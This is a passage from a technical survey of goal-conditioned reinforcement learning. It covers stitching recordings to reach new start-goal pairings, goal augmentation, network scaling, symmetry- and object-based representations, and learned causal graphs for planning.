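The induction behind horizon generalisation starts from a policy that has mastered near goals everywhere. Relabelling with distant goals can damage that mastery, so adding them to a cloned policy's training may undermine the skill that longer trips depend on.

The effect of training on distant goals depends heavily on which part of the system learns from them. A value or distance function needs information from distant goals, and MQE failed completely when it learned from single steps alone. A cloning loss, however, trains the network to predict an action from the goal, and a distant goal may be unrelated to that action. Methods such as SAW learn values for distant goals but take much of their guidance about actions from nearby ones, which seems sensible.

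The usefulness of training on distant goals also depends on the task. In a maze with few alternative routes, a distant goal often determines the next turn, so training on it is useful. In tasks with several objects, the agent can reach the same result by handling them in many different orders, so the goal doesn't determine the next action. This could explain why Sobolev bootstrapping helped more in manipulation tasks than in mazes, although the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

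Training on distant goals can even help cloning when the test pairs would otherwise be missing from training. Lawson and colleagues point out that ordinary relabelling never pairs a start with a goal from a different recording. They add such pairs by generating goals at places that the recorded behaviour could plausibly lead to. Goals drawn at random from the dataset lack that connection to the behaviour, and they hurt every method in the oracle tests, as they usually did on *OGBench*.

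Another option is to keep the distant goal but also give the policy nearer subgoals. Choi and colleagues' method generates a chain of subgoals inside one network, from the most distant to the nearest, and then chooses an action based on the whole chain and the final goal. The nearest subgoal provides information about the next action that the final goal lacks. The method is only as good as its subgoals, and a policy that depends on them is by definition not planning-invariant.

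The oracle test also helps diagnose any policy that fails at distant goals. If the policy succeeds when given perfect nearby subgoals, it has kept its basic skills and needs better distance estimates or a planner. If it still fails, adding distant goals to training is unlikely to help, and the designers should first increase the share of near goals or train a separate short-range teacher. Testing quasimetric policies the same way would show whether their structure also helps them keep the ability to reach nearby goals when the training data include distant ones.

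## Known starts and goals in new pairings

Maze tests of distance usually also pair starts and goals in new ways. If every recording covers only a few metres, a start and a goal at opposite ends of the maze have never occurred together, although the data contain both places. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) compares this to arriving at an airport and wanting to see a new tourist sight. You have never made that trip, but you know how to find the taxi rank, and a taxi can take you anywhere.

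Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to reach a familiar goal from a familiar start when the training data never pairs the two. It is one kind of stitching, a term researchers also use for finding a short route that is rare in the data and for improving on the policies that collected the data. A method may be able to do either of these and still fail on new pairings of starts and goals.

### A route that no recording contains

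Ghugare and colleagues illustrate the problem with five states arranged in a cross, with state 3 in the middle. One policy starts in state 2 and moves up, through state 3, to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and moves right, through state 3, to state 4. States 4 and 5 are dead ends, and each policy supplies half of the recordings.

To get from 2 to 4, an agent should go up to 3 and then right. The data contain both steps, but no recording that starts in 2 reaches 4, so relabelling goals with later states from the same recording never pairs a start in 2 with a goal in 4.

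Now pool the recordings and clone them without any goal. In state 3, the cloned policy goes up half the time and right half the time. If it starts in state 2, its discounted probability of being in state 4 is

(1 − γ) · (γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2,

or about 0.49 for γ = 0.99. Under the original policies this probability is exactly 0. Overall, the cloned policy visits every state as often as the original two do. Only the pairings of earlier and later states differ.

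More recordings from the same two policies cannot help, because the pair of state 2 and goal 4 has probability zero under both. The cloning loss has no term for this pair, so the network can output any action there without penalty. The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover only new samples from the training distribution, and this pair is outside it.

Ghugare and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the goal and the recent states and actions, on new pairings of known starts and goals in point mazes. Training it on ten times as much data (10 million steps) barely improved its success, and adding layers had no effect.

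When such a policy succeeds, it may be by luck. On a similar five-state grid, three of ten training runs reached the goal. The successful networks had learned to go up from the start whatever the goal, while the other seven had learned to go right for that goal whatever the state. Both rules fit the recordings perfectly. When the researchers randomised the data collection so that the correct first action depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. On a seven-state grid, the same change cut the number of successful runs from ten to zero.

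### How temporal-difference learning joins the routes

Q-learning can find the missing route. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, that γ = 0.99, and that all values start at 0. For goal 4, the recorded step from 3 to 4 gives

Q(3, right, 4) = 1.

The recorded step from 2 to 3 then gives

Q(2, up, 4) = 0 + 0.99 · max( Q(3, up, 4), Q(3, right, 4) ) = 0.99.

The update takes the best action known in state 3, whichever recording it came from, so it doesn't matter that the recording with the step from 2 to 3 went on to state 5. But the learner must apply goal 4 to that step. Later states in the same recording never include state 4, so the learner needs some training goals from elsewhere in the dataset.

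Contrastive reinforcement learning is a Monte Carlo method, meaning it learns from the whole observed outcome instead of from the estimate at the next state. In its training data, state 2 and goal 4 occur only as an unrelated pair, so an exact learner would conclude that state 4 is unreachable from state 2. If a contrastive network does stitch, the ability must come from how it generalises.

### Taking the goal from another recording

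Cloning can also learn the missing route if someone adds the missing pair to its training data. Ghugare and colleagues do this with temporal goal augmentation:

1. Before training, divide all recorded states into groups of similar states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Draw a state s, its recorded action a, and a goal g from later in the same recording.
3. With probability 0.5, pick a random state w from the same group as g. It will often belong to a different recording.
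4. Replace g with a state from later in w's recording, and train the policy to take action a in state s for this new goal.

In the five-state example, s is state 2, a is "up" and g is state 3. The other recording also passes through state 3 and continues to state 4, so state 4 can be the new goal. This produces the missing training example, "in state 2 with goal 4, go up".

The experiments tested the idea on ten tasks, including point and ant mazes and four image-based tasks. In the mazes, each data-collecting policy stayed within its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others, and each test pair had its start and goal in different regions. The experiments needed new data because most test pairs in a standard maze dataset also occurred in its training data. In one image-based task, which used a target score instead of a goal, each recorded policy had collected one of two keys,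 and the agent had to collect both at test time.

Augmentation improved performance by a factor of up to 2.5. It helped in five of the six mazes with ordinary state inputs. It also helped a plain feedforward policy on all four image-based tasks and the Decision Transformer on three of them.

The method groups states by the distance between them. The simplest measure, straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe the states, worked surprisingly well even for images. Grouping by position alone improved the results further, presumably because an ant's joint angles are of little use in predicting where it can go next. The theory assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, which is false for states on opposite sides of a thin wall. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*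 that a Decision Transformer trained this way often planned paths through walls.

The theory also covers only one switch between recordings for each new goal. If a trip requires parts of three recordings, augmentation may never pair its start with its goal, and the network then has to generalise from shorter combinations.

Lei and colleagues instead give the policy an extra input, an estimate of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. During training, the estimate is for the recorded action. At test, the policy receives the highest estimate that the data seem to support. This method beat goal augmentation in the point and ant mazes. However, the model that produces the estimates is trained on goals from the same recording, so in the five-state example its training data would also never pair state 2 with goal 4, and the method's success must depend partly on generalisation. In a related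 test with target scores instead of goals, the method's scores on six ant-maze datasets totalled 316, compared with 126 for the Decision Transformer and 432 for implicit Q-learning, which uses temporal differences.

### Generating goals with a model of the future

Lawson and colleagues remove both the need for a distance and the limit of one switch. Their method, TD-Aug, uses a geometric horizon model, a generative model that takes a state and an action and produces a state the agent might be in after a random number of steps, 1/(1 − γ) on average. Its predictions M should satisfy

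M(·|s,a) = (1 − γ) · P(·|s,a) + γ · E[ M(·|s′,a′) ].

With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the recorded next state s′. Otherwise, it is a state that the model generates from s′ and the next action a′. This is temporal-difference learning applied to whole states instead of values, and in the same way, it can teach the model to predict distant states in one recording from a state in another.

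Long horizons make this difficult. At γ = 0.998, only 0.2% of the targets would be real states, and the model's errors would feed back into its training. Lawson and colleagues therefore use real states for a stretch of the recording and the model's own predictions beyond it. With their settings for the point mazes, about 20% of the targets are real. The cloned policy then trains on half real and half generated goals.

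TD-Aug improved results in the point mazes on average, but its effect varied widely between mazes. Success rates are in percent. The third column shows a control model that learned only from later states in the same recording, so it could not join recordings.

| Maze | Cloning | Goals from the control model | Goals from TD-Aug | QRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 55 | 70 | 99 | 88 |
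| Large | 26 | 28 | 97 | 89 |
| Giant | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| With random teleporters | 44 | 48 | 66 | 2 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 79 | 58 |

The control model supplied just as many synthetic goals but improved the average by only six points, which is good evidence that the new pairings made the difference. Goal augmentation by clustering averaged 50%. QRL, the quasimetric method, matched TD-Aug in the giant maze but almost always failed with teleporters, where the outcome of a step is random.

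The researchers also cut robot-manipulation data into short recordings, each with one action such as moving a cube or pressing a button, and tested the methods on tasks with several steps. With the short recordings, cloning succeeded 13% of the time and TD-Aug 52%. Cloning on the original, longer recordings reached 44%, so the generated goals more than offset the loss from cutting.

The method worked less well with images. In two visual ant mazes, it raised average success from 29% to 56%, but a standard image-based cloning network already reached 45%. In the larger maze, TD-Aug succeeded only 28% of the time. HIQL, a hierarchical method in which one policy proposes nearby subgoals and another pursues them, averaged 69% on the same two mazes. Generated goals also raised contrastive learning's average success in the point mazes from 4% to 36%, though it still succeeded only 1% of the time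 in the giant maze.

The choice of a′ limits where recordings can join. In the mazes, a′ is the next action in the recording. In the five-state example, the recording from state 2 goes up again in state 3, so an exact model would still never generate state 4. To do so, it would have to draw a′ from all the actions recorded in state 3. The manipulation version does something similar, using a learned model of the next actions. Using the recorded next action probably does little harm in mazes, where recordings overlap for longer and a network gives similar outputs for similar actions.

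Lawson and colleagues also prove that training only on goals from an exact model amounts to cloning with each action weighted by its value under the mixture of recorded policies. This is one step of policy improvement, whereas Q-learning keeps improving the policy. TD-Aug can therefore learn a new route but may not learn the best one.

### Moving boxes on a grid

In the five-state example, both recordings pass through exactly the same state, which hardly ever happens in realistic tasks. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which almost never does. If recordings share no state, temporal-difference learning can join them only if the network gives similar values to similar states. In that case, perhaps a Monte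 Carlo method with a good enough network could stitch them too.

The test environment is a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target squares. There are no walls, so the agent cannot get stuck. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid have 560 possible arrangements, and eight on a 5 × 5 grid have over a million. The agents collected their own data, 500 million steps in total.

One test uses a 6 × 6 grid divided into quarters. In training, the agent moves all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent quarter. At test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by moving them to an adjacent quarter twice. The starting arrangements and goals are all familiar from training, but they are paired in new ways.

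With one box, a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses temporal differences, was nearly perfect on both the training and test tasks. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive learning and C-learning, did far worse at test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success at test, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes.

The four-box failure was partly due to unfamiliar states. The agent should move all the boxes to an adjacent quarter and then move them all again. If it moves one box to the final quarter while the others are still behind, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test open if good solutions are likely to leave the trained states, and closed if all good solutions can stay within those states. A low score on an open test may be due to poor stitching, trouble with unfamiliar states, or both.

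The closed test changes the number of boxes the agent has to move. With three boxes on a 5 × 5 grid, one box starts on its target in training and the agent moves the other two. At test, the agent has to move all three. The boxes can be anywhere in training, so every arrangement is familiar.

The Monte Carlo methods did much better in this setting. Contrastive learning and C-learning performed only slightly worse at test than in training, and DQN with temporal differences performed almost as well. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored badly. Contrastive learning also worked with four boxes after training on tasks that required moving three. When more boxes started on their targets in training, performance dropped more at test for all the methods, but DQN was affected least.

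Monte Carlo methods can therefore stitch, but I doubt that familiar states entirely explain their success. The diagonal test with a single box allows few unfamiliar arrangements, yet they had a large gap there too. Moving one extra box may be an easier change than crossing to a new quarter.

The training limits in these tests are also looser than in the five-state example. They restrict only the goals the agent is given, while relabelling creates goals from any state the agent reaches. An untrained agent that wanders about with a box could carry it into the diagonal quarter, or pick up the box that was already on its target, so some of the "new" pairs may occur in its data.

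On the closed test with three boxes, on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids, replacing the ordinary distance in contrastive learning with a quasimetric lowered success, slowed learning and widened the gap between training and test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because every trip on the grid takes as long in one direction as in the other, so a network that can represent different distances each way only adds complexity. Quasimetric networks did help in the ant maze described earlier, so their value seems to depend on the environment.

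### How far larger networks replace special algorithms

Larger networks clearly help some agents that collect their own data, but there is much less evidence that they help agents trained on fixed datasets, where specialized algorithms still make a large difference.

On the closed box test, Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced a critic (the network that estimates values) that had two layers of 256 units with one that had eight layers of 1,024 units and roughly a hundred times as many weights. The gap between training and test narrowed for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, and they concluded that network size matters more than the choice between the two. But the larger critic also had shortcut connections between layers and a different activation function, so size may not explain the whole improvement. They ran this comparison only on the closed test, so the results don't show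 whether a large critic would help on the diagonal test with four boxes, where an improvement would matter most. The abstract of a later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes the more modest claim that the advantage of temporal-difference learning shrinks as networks grow.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, but tested new pairings only with 4, 16 and 64. An ant in a U-shaped maze trained with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, and was tested on goals up to 6 units away. With 4 layers, it reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. This test changes the distance as well as the pairing, and the 3-unit limit again applies to the requested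 goals, while the critic learns from any later state in the episode.

The learned values suggest why depth helps. In a related maze, where the ant must first move away from its goal, a 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between. The values from a 64-layer critic followed the shape of the maze.

Depth did not make up for missing data, however. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored little. Adding layers beyond four did not improve the standard temporal-difference methods they tried. But larger critics helped temporal-difference methods too in the box study, so the benefit probably depends on the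 algorithm, the task and the network design.

With fixed datasets, larger networks mostly did not help. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced the success of contrastive learning in two of three *OGBench* environments and improved it slightly in the third, an ant maze that requires stitching. Plain goal-conditioned behavioral cloning also improved with depth in that maze, but QRL did not improve in a giant point maze. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* used datasets of up to a billion steps and found that larger models did not fix the poor scaling of standard offline methods, but that shortening the horizon helped.

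*Transitive RL* (Park et al., 2026) estimates the value of a long trip by repeatedly splitting it in two and combining the values of the parts. In principle, a 1,000-step recording then needs about 10 rounds of updates, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary temporal-difference learning. The method outperformed earlier offline methods on very long tasks.

Temporal-difference learning alone doesn't guarantee good stitching either. In a medium-sized ant maze with short recordings, *MSPR* (2026) reports 45% success for plain cloning and 34% for GCIQL, a form of Q-learning. HIQL, which combines temporal-difference values with subgoals, reached 93% and also had the highest score in the other four stitching environments of that comparison. But HIQL averaged 30% in the point mazes that Lawson and colleagues used, and 2% on their shortened manipulation recordings.

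*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates subgoals with a diffusion model and matches or beats other methods in several stitching mazes, although HIQL still does better in some of the ant and humanoid mazes. Since no method is best everywhere, someone with a fixed dataset should first check whether its recordings overlap enough to contain a route from start to goal, then compare a subgoal method with goal augmentation before trying a larger network.

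## Representations that carry over to new goals

Stitching methods connect a start to a new goal by joining recordings. Representing states and goals in a suitable form can also help a policy get from a start to a new goal. For example, a network that receives the displacement from a block to its target gets the same input for "10 cm to the left" anywhere on the table, while a network that receives the coordinates of the block and the target has to learn that these cases are alike.

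The designer can't tell from training data which cases are alike, so they have to know or guess a regularity and build it in, as with the triangle inequality in quasimetric networks. The policy then generalises as far as the regularity holds. Learned causal graphs are an attempt to get more of this structure from data.

### Rotating the whole problem

On an open table, pushing a block north is the same job as pushing it east. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, assume that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same when a rotation R turns the state, action and goal together. They prove that the best values and policy then satisfy

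Q*(Rs, Ra, Rg) = Q*(s,a,g) and π*(Rs, Rg) = R π*(s,g).

The proof treats the state and goal as one larger state and applies a known result for ordinary decision processes. R rotates only horizontal quantities, so heights and the gripper's opening do not change.

The method redesigns the two networks behind the contrastive score φ(s,a)·ψ(g). Each network outputs 64 lists of eight numbers, and turning its input by 45 degrees shifts every list by one place. A smaller example, with one list of four numbers and turns of 90 degrees, shows why this works:

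- original: (3,0,1,0)·(2,1,0,0) = 6
- everything turned: (0,3,0,1)·(0,2,1,0) = 6
- only the goal turned: (3,0,1,0)·(0,2,1,0) = 1

Rotating the whole problem doesn't change the score, but the score still depends on where the goal lies relative to the state. Tangri and colleagues also tried collapsing each list to a single number, which did far worse. Rotating only the goal then doesn't change the score either, so a goal on the left gets the same score as one on the right.

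To test unseen goals, agents practised pushing and pick-and-place with goals in one quadrant of the workspace, then attempted goals in all four. The equivariant agent did better than ordinary contrastive learning and varied less between runs, but both did worse than agents that had practised everywhere. If the symmetry were exact, quarter turns would transfer the skill from the first quadrant to the other three without loss. The gap may arise because the arm's fixed base breaks the symmetry, or because the narrower practice taught the agent less. As in the box-moving tests, relabelling could still supply goals from outside the restricted range.

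The benefit of equivariance is easiest to measure on small offline datasets, although these tests did not deliberately shift the goals. With five demonstrations of reaching, the equivariant agent succeeded 90% of the time and the ordinary agent 57%. With ten demonstrations, the rates were 97% and 90% for reaching, and 36% and 28% for pushing. Symmetry seems to help most when data are scarce, as one would expect if it makes up for missing examples.

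Rotation doesn't change a goal's distance from the centre, so in the moving-point task described earlier, it could turn goals on the upper half of the circle into goals on the lower half, but not into goals on a circle of twice the radius. A wall on one side of the table breaks the symmetry altogether. Gravity breaks it for rotations that tilt the table. Pushing a block north can be rotated into pushing it east, but not into lifting it, because lifting requires a grasp and pushing doesn't. Tangri and colleagues tried a set of 24 three-dimensional rotations only on reaching, where the gripper carries nothing, and it did no better than the simpler networks. An approximate symmetry can still be useful. Their method also helped with images from a slightly tilted camera, where rotating the table does not exactly rotate the picture.

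### Ignoring the background

Camera images contain much that has nothing to do with the goal. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* models an image as a function of the true state s and an irrelevant factor, such as the wallpaper, and assumes that every image belongs to exactly one state. The aim is an encoder Φ that satisfies

Φ(x^e(s)) = Φ(x^e′(s′)) if and only if s = s′,

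where x^e(s) is the image of state s in environment e.

The hard part is finding images that show the same state in front of different backgrounds when the agent sees only images. Aligned sampling does this by replaying one sequence of actions in every training environment. If the starting state and the dynamics are almost deterministic, the arm passes through nearly the same states each time. One loss then pulls the average codes of matching images together. An encoder could satisfy it by giving every image the same code, so a second loss,

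−E[ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖² ],

pushes apart the codes of random images x and x̃ from the same environment. Replays made up about 15% of the data, and the rest came from ordinary exploration with Skew-Fit. Without replays, the first loss matched images of different states, and the agent learned badly even in the training environments.

The agents trained in three environments with still backgrounds and were tested on unseen backgrounds, including moving video. On the task of setting a door to a given angle, the average error was 0.106 with alignment, 0.194 for plain Skew-Fit, and 0.162 for Skew-Fit with randomly altered images. Skew-Fit trained in a single environment reached 0.057 on the same task. If that is the best attainable result, alignment removed about 64% of plain Skew-Fit's avoidable error. On the other three tasks, it removed between 53% and 63%.

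Alignment makes a familiar state recognisable against a new background, but it doesn't train the policy to reach a door angle it has never practised. It could also make some new goals impossible. Because the training environments varied the objects' appearance, a good encoder should learn to discard colour, and it then couldn't distinguish a request for the red block from one for the blue block. The people who set up the environments decide which features are irrelevant, and the method requires knowing which environment each image came from.

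### Coarser goals and relative goals

Throwing away detail can be useful even when the detail is relevant. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, split the encoder's output into G segments c_1, …, c_G and replace each with the nearest of L learned code vectors e_j:

o_i = argmin_j ‖c_i − e_j‖.

Two segments with ten codes each can describe 100 goals. When the method was trained on images of coloured digits, one segment came to represent mostly shape and the other mostly colour. With such a division, a blue hexagon would be a new combination of two codes that a policy had already encountered in pink hexagons and blue boxes. However, the loss does not enforce this division.

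In a small spiral maze, agents trained on 8 or 16 goals reached four new goals in fewer steps when they used discrete codes. The number of segments needs to be chosen carefully, because on a separate exploration task the agent scored 0.96 with 16 segments but only 0.70 with 8, compared with 0.93 without codes.

The paper's abstract describes a lower bound on returns for out-of-distribution goals, but the theorem draws its test goals from the same distribution as the training goals, so "unseen" goals are just new draws. Discrete codes remove one penalty from the bound, but that penalty shrinks to zero anyway as the number of training goals grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover goal shift, and the codes clearly make one kind of shift worse. If two targets a centimetre apart share all their codes, the policy can't distinguish them, so it will perform poorly when test goals require more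 precision than training goals did.

Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead group goals by what the agent has to do next. They start from HIQL, in which a high-level policy gives a low-level policy a code for a nearby waypoint. HIQL learns this code together with its value function, so two waypoints at the same distance, one to the left and one to the right, can end up with similar codes although they require opposite actions. The first new method, ARLi, learns the code together with the low-level policy, which groups waypoints by action. The second, ARLe, also makes the low-level value of a waypoint w depend only on its displacement from the state:

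V(s,w) = V_low(w − s).

Whatever the recordings reveal about moving down one corridor then applies to all corridors.

An error bound in the paper helps explain the advantage. The bound grows with κ, the largest ratio of how often the best policy uses a combination of state, goal and action to how often that combination appears in the data. Suppose the best policy spends half its time at each of two identical corners, which supply 10% and 0% of the data. κ is then infinite because the second corner never appears in the data. If the learner treats the two corners as one, κ is 100% / 10% = 10. This argument assumes that both corners require the same actions.

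The table gives success rates in percent on some of the *OGBench* environments. IQL has no hierarchy.

| Environment | IQL | HIQL | ARLi | ARLe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 30 | 49 | 78 | 88 |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 100 | 27 | 86 | 44 |
| Two cubes | 50 | 2 | 53 | 67 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 1 | 22 | 49 | 38 |
| Giant ant maze | 0 | 38 | 48 | 42 |
| Giant point maze | 0 | 55 | 48 | 16 |

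ARLi and ARLe use two value functions where HIQL uses one, but this doesn't explain their success, because two versions of HIQL with a second value function scored only 0% and 17% on the larger puzzle.

A wrong assumption can hurt performance, as in the point maze, where a waypoint just behind a wall has the same displacement as one across open floor but takes much longer to reach. Walls can't be the whole explanation, since the ant maze also has them and ARLe did about as well as HIQL there. Wibault and colleagues also suspect that encoding a two-number displacement as a point in ten dimensions adds noise.

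These tests stay within the area the recordings cover. In a new region, the displacement to a waypoint would still be a familiar input for ARLe's low-level value function. However, its low-level policy also receives the absolute state, which lets it react to local obstacles but would be unfamiliar there. It is hard to guess which effect would matter more.

### Sharing parameters across objects

Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) note in *EC-Diffuser* that n objects, each with m possible places, have mⁿ possible goal arrangements and n! orders in which an agent can handle them. Six cubes with 100 possible places each have a trillion arrangements and 720 orders. Object-wise networks cope with this by applying the same parameters to every object and accepting any number of objects as input.

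Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, first use a separately trained image model to break camera images into small parts, each with a position, a size and visual features. A Transformer then processes the parts. This type of network updates its description of each part with a weighted average of information from the others. Their theory assumes that the true values have a similar form for any number of objects N:

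Q*(s_1, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) · Σ_i [ Σ_j α(s_i,s_j,a) · v(s_j,a) / Σ_j α(s_i,s_j,a) ].

Here v is what object j contributes and α is how much it matters to object i. Suppose a network of this form has value errors below ε and errors in its normalised weights below δ for up to M objects. With M + k objects, its value error is then at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) · δ / (1 − γ),

for k up to M − 1. Training on three cubes therefore gives a guarantee for at most five. With five, the second term is 17δ times the largest possible value, so the weights must be accurate to within about 0.06 before the bound rules anything out.

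In the experiments, an agent trained to push three cubes to their targets could also push more cubes, though less reliably. Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, later ran a harder offline test that mixes pushing with picking and placing. Both agents trained on three cubes, and the table gives the percentage of trials in which every cube reached its target.

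| Cubes at test | Pushing, online, images (2024) | Offline, exact positions, no subgoals | Offline, exact positions, subgoals | Offline, images, subgoals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 83.8 | 51.5 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 31.8 | 65.3 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 19.3 | 49.0 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 39.8 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 9.5 |

Part of the decline occurs because every additional cube is another chance to fail. With three cubes, the 2024 agent placed 94.2% of individual cubes correctly. If it had kept that rate with six cubes, and the placements were independent, it would have completed 0.942⁶ ≈ 70% of the six-cube tasks. It completed 39.8%, so roughly 14 points of the 44-point drop come from requiring six correct placements instead of three, and 30 come from placing each cube less reliably. More cubes also make the task longer, so these tests change both the number of objects and the horizon.

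The variety of interactions in training also matters. Agents trained with one or two cubes did much worse when the test added one more. The 2024 paper suggests that three cubes get in each other's way often enough for the agent to learn to handle such interference.

The 2026 method generates subgoals with a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise step by step. The model proposes several states that the agent could reach soon. The agent discards any that its value function estimates are too far away, then pursues the one closest to the final goal. These subgoals required moving only 1.4 of the three cubes on average. Subgoals from a network trained by weighted regression required moving almost all of them, because that network averages over different possible futures. The low-level policy can already move one or two cubes, however many others are on the table.

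Cloning has the same averaging problem because demonstrations handle the objects in different orders. Qi and colleagues found that an object-wise Transformer alone wasn't enough, so they also used a diffusion model to generate the actions. In the 2026 tests with exact positions, their method scored 45% with three cubes, 43% with four and 9% with six.

These methods work because one cube behaves much like another. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier object-based work for assuming that objects are interchangeable, which is false of cars and bicycles, for example. The criticism applies less to a Transformer that receives each object's features, since it can learn to treat different objects differently, but those features must have appeared in training. When Haramati and colleagues doubled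 the cubes' length and width, the pushing agent's success rate fell from 92% to 3%, although it was 90% with star-shaped objects of about the original size. With unfamiliar colours, the agent succeeded 38% to 55% of the time. The image model replaced new colours with the nearest ones from its training, turning orange into yellow, for example, so two different cubes could look identical to the policy.

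The designer must also find a way to divide images into objects. Replacing the image model with slot attention, another method for this, made no difference with one cube. With two cubes, slot attention often put both into a single slot. The agent then learned to push them to a point midway between their targets, and its success rate was close to zero.

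## Learning a causal graph and planning with it

The methods in the previous section rely on regularities that designers know in advance, such as rotational symmetry or the similarity between cubes. Ding and colleagues try to learn a useful regularity from data. Their method, GRADER, learns which variables influence which, trains a model of the environment that ignores all other connections, and plans with that model to reach the goal it is given. In their experiments, this made agents far more robust to broken correlations and to goals with more parts. The experiments support the idea better than the theory does, because the paper's proven guarantee concerns only the training objective.

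### Pink hexagons and blue boxes

Suppose a robot arm tries to drop the coloured shapes described earlier into a hexagonal hole. The hexagons are pink and the boxes are blue in training, and the colours are swapped at test. Only an object's shape determines whether it fits, but its colour predicts this equally well in the training data.

A structural causal model describes such a situation with one equation per variable. The next value of variable j depends on its direct causes, known as its parents PA_j, and on some independent noise U_j:

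s′_j = f_j( PA_j, U_j ).

The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. The parents of "in the hole" are the object's shape and the arm's action, so the graph has no arrow from colour to "in the hole".

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves all the other equations alone. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish intervening, written do(·), from merely observing. If half of the objects are hexagons, then in training

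P( fits | colour = pink ) = 1, but P( fits | do(colour = pink) ) = 1/2,

because painting every object pink doesn't turn boxes into hexagons. After the swap, the first probability drops to 0 while the second is still 1/2. The correlation between colour and fit is spurious. It existed only because whoever chose the training objects matched colours to shapes.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which specifies mechanisms and therefore supports interventions. An agent that must put a blue hexagon in the hole has to predict what will happen to an object it has never handled. A predictor that relies on colour will wrongly predict that the blue hexagon won't fit, while one that receives only the shape and the action will predict correctly because it has been trained on many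 hexagons.

### A likelihood with an unknown graph

Most reinforcement learning asks which actions will achieve a goal. Ding and colleagues ask instead how probable a recorded trajectory τ is, given that it achieved its goal s*. They treat the causal graph G as a latent variable, meaning something that shaped the data but doesn't appear in it. The likelihood is then an average over all possible graphs:

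log p(τ|s*) = log Σ_G p(τ|G,s*) · p(G).

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With ten state variables and ten action variables, there are 200 possible arrows and 2²⁰⁰ possible graphs. Variational inference replaces the sum with a lower bound that needs only an estimate q(G|τ) of which graphs are plausible given the data. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

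log p(τ|s*) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ|G,s*) ] − KL( q(G|τ) ‖ p(G) ).

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transitions and action choices, so its logarithm is a sum. Ding and colleagues assume that starting states and goals are uniformly distributed, which makes their terms constant. This leaves the training objective

J = E_q Σ_t [ log p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,G) + log π(a_t|s_t,s*,G) ] − KL( q ‖ p ).

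The first term rewards a model that predicts the next state well. The second rewards a policy that chooses the actions that led to the goal. The third penalises graphs that are unlikely under the prior. If the prior gives every arrow the same probability ε_G and q puts all its probability on a single graph, the third term is, apart from a constant, the number of arrows times log( (1 − ε_G)/ε_G ). With ε_G = 0.1, each arrow adds about 2.2 to the penalty, so it is worth including only if it improves the predictions by at least that much.

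### The training loop

In practice, GRADER does not optimise the three terms together. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a goal from p_train(g), plan and act, and store the resulting transitions.
2. Test every possible arrow on the stored data.
3. Train the model, using only the arrows that passed.

The model predicts each state variable with a separate gated recurrent unit, a small network that processes its inputs one after another. The unit starts from the variable's current value and then processes the variable's other parents in the causal graph, so it can handle any number of them. It takes no input from variables that aren't parents.

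The planner uses random shooting, a very simple planning method. It draws many random action sequences, simulates each one with the model, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It then plans again from the new state. GRADER drew between 100 and 1,000 sequences of 5 to 20 steps each, depending on the environment. It has no policy network, so the planner takes the place of the policy term in J.

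Only the planner receives the goal, so a new goal can't cause errors in the learned networks as an unfamiliar input, as it can in a cloned policy. Goal shift still affects the model indirectly, by changing which states it has to simulate. For example, if the goal is a blue hexagon in the hole, the planner needs accurate predictions about blue hexagons.

### Testing for an arrow

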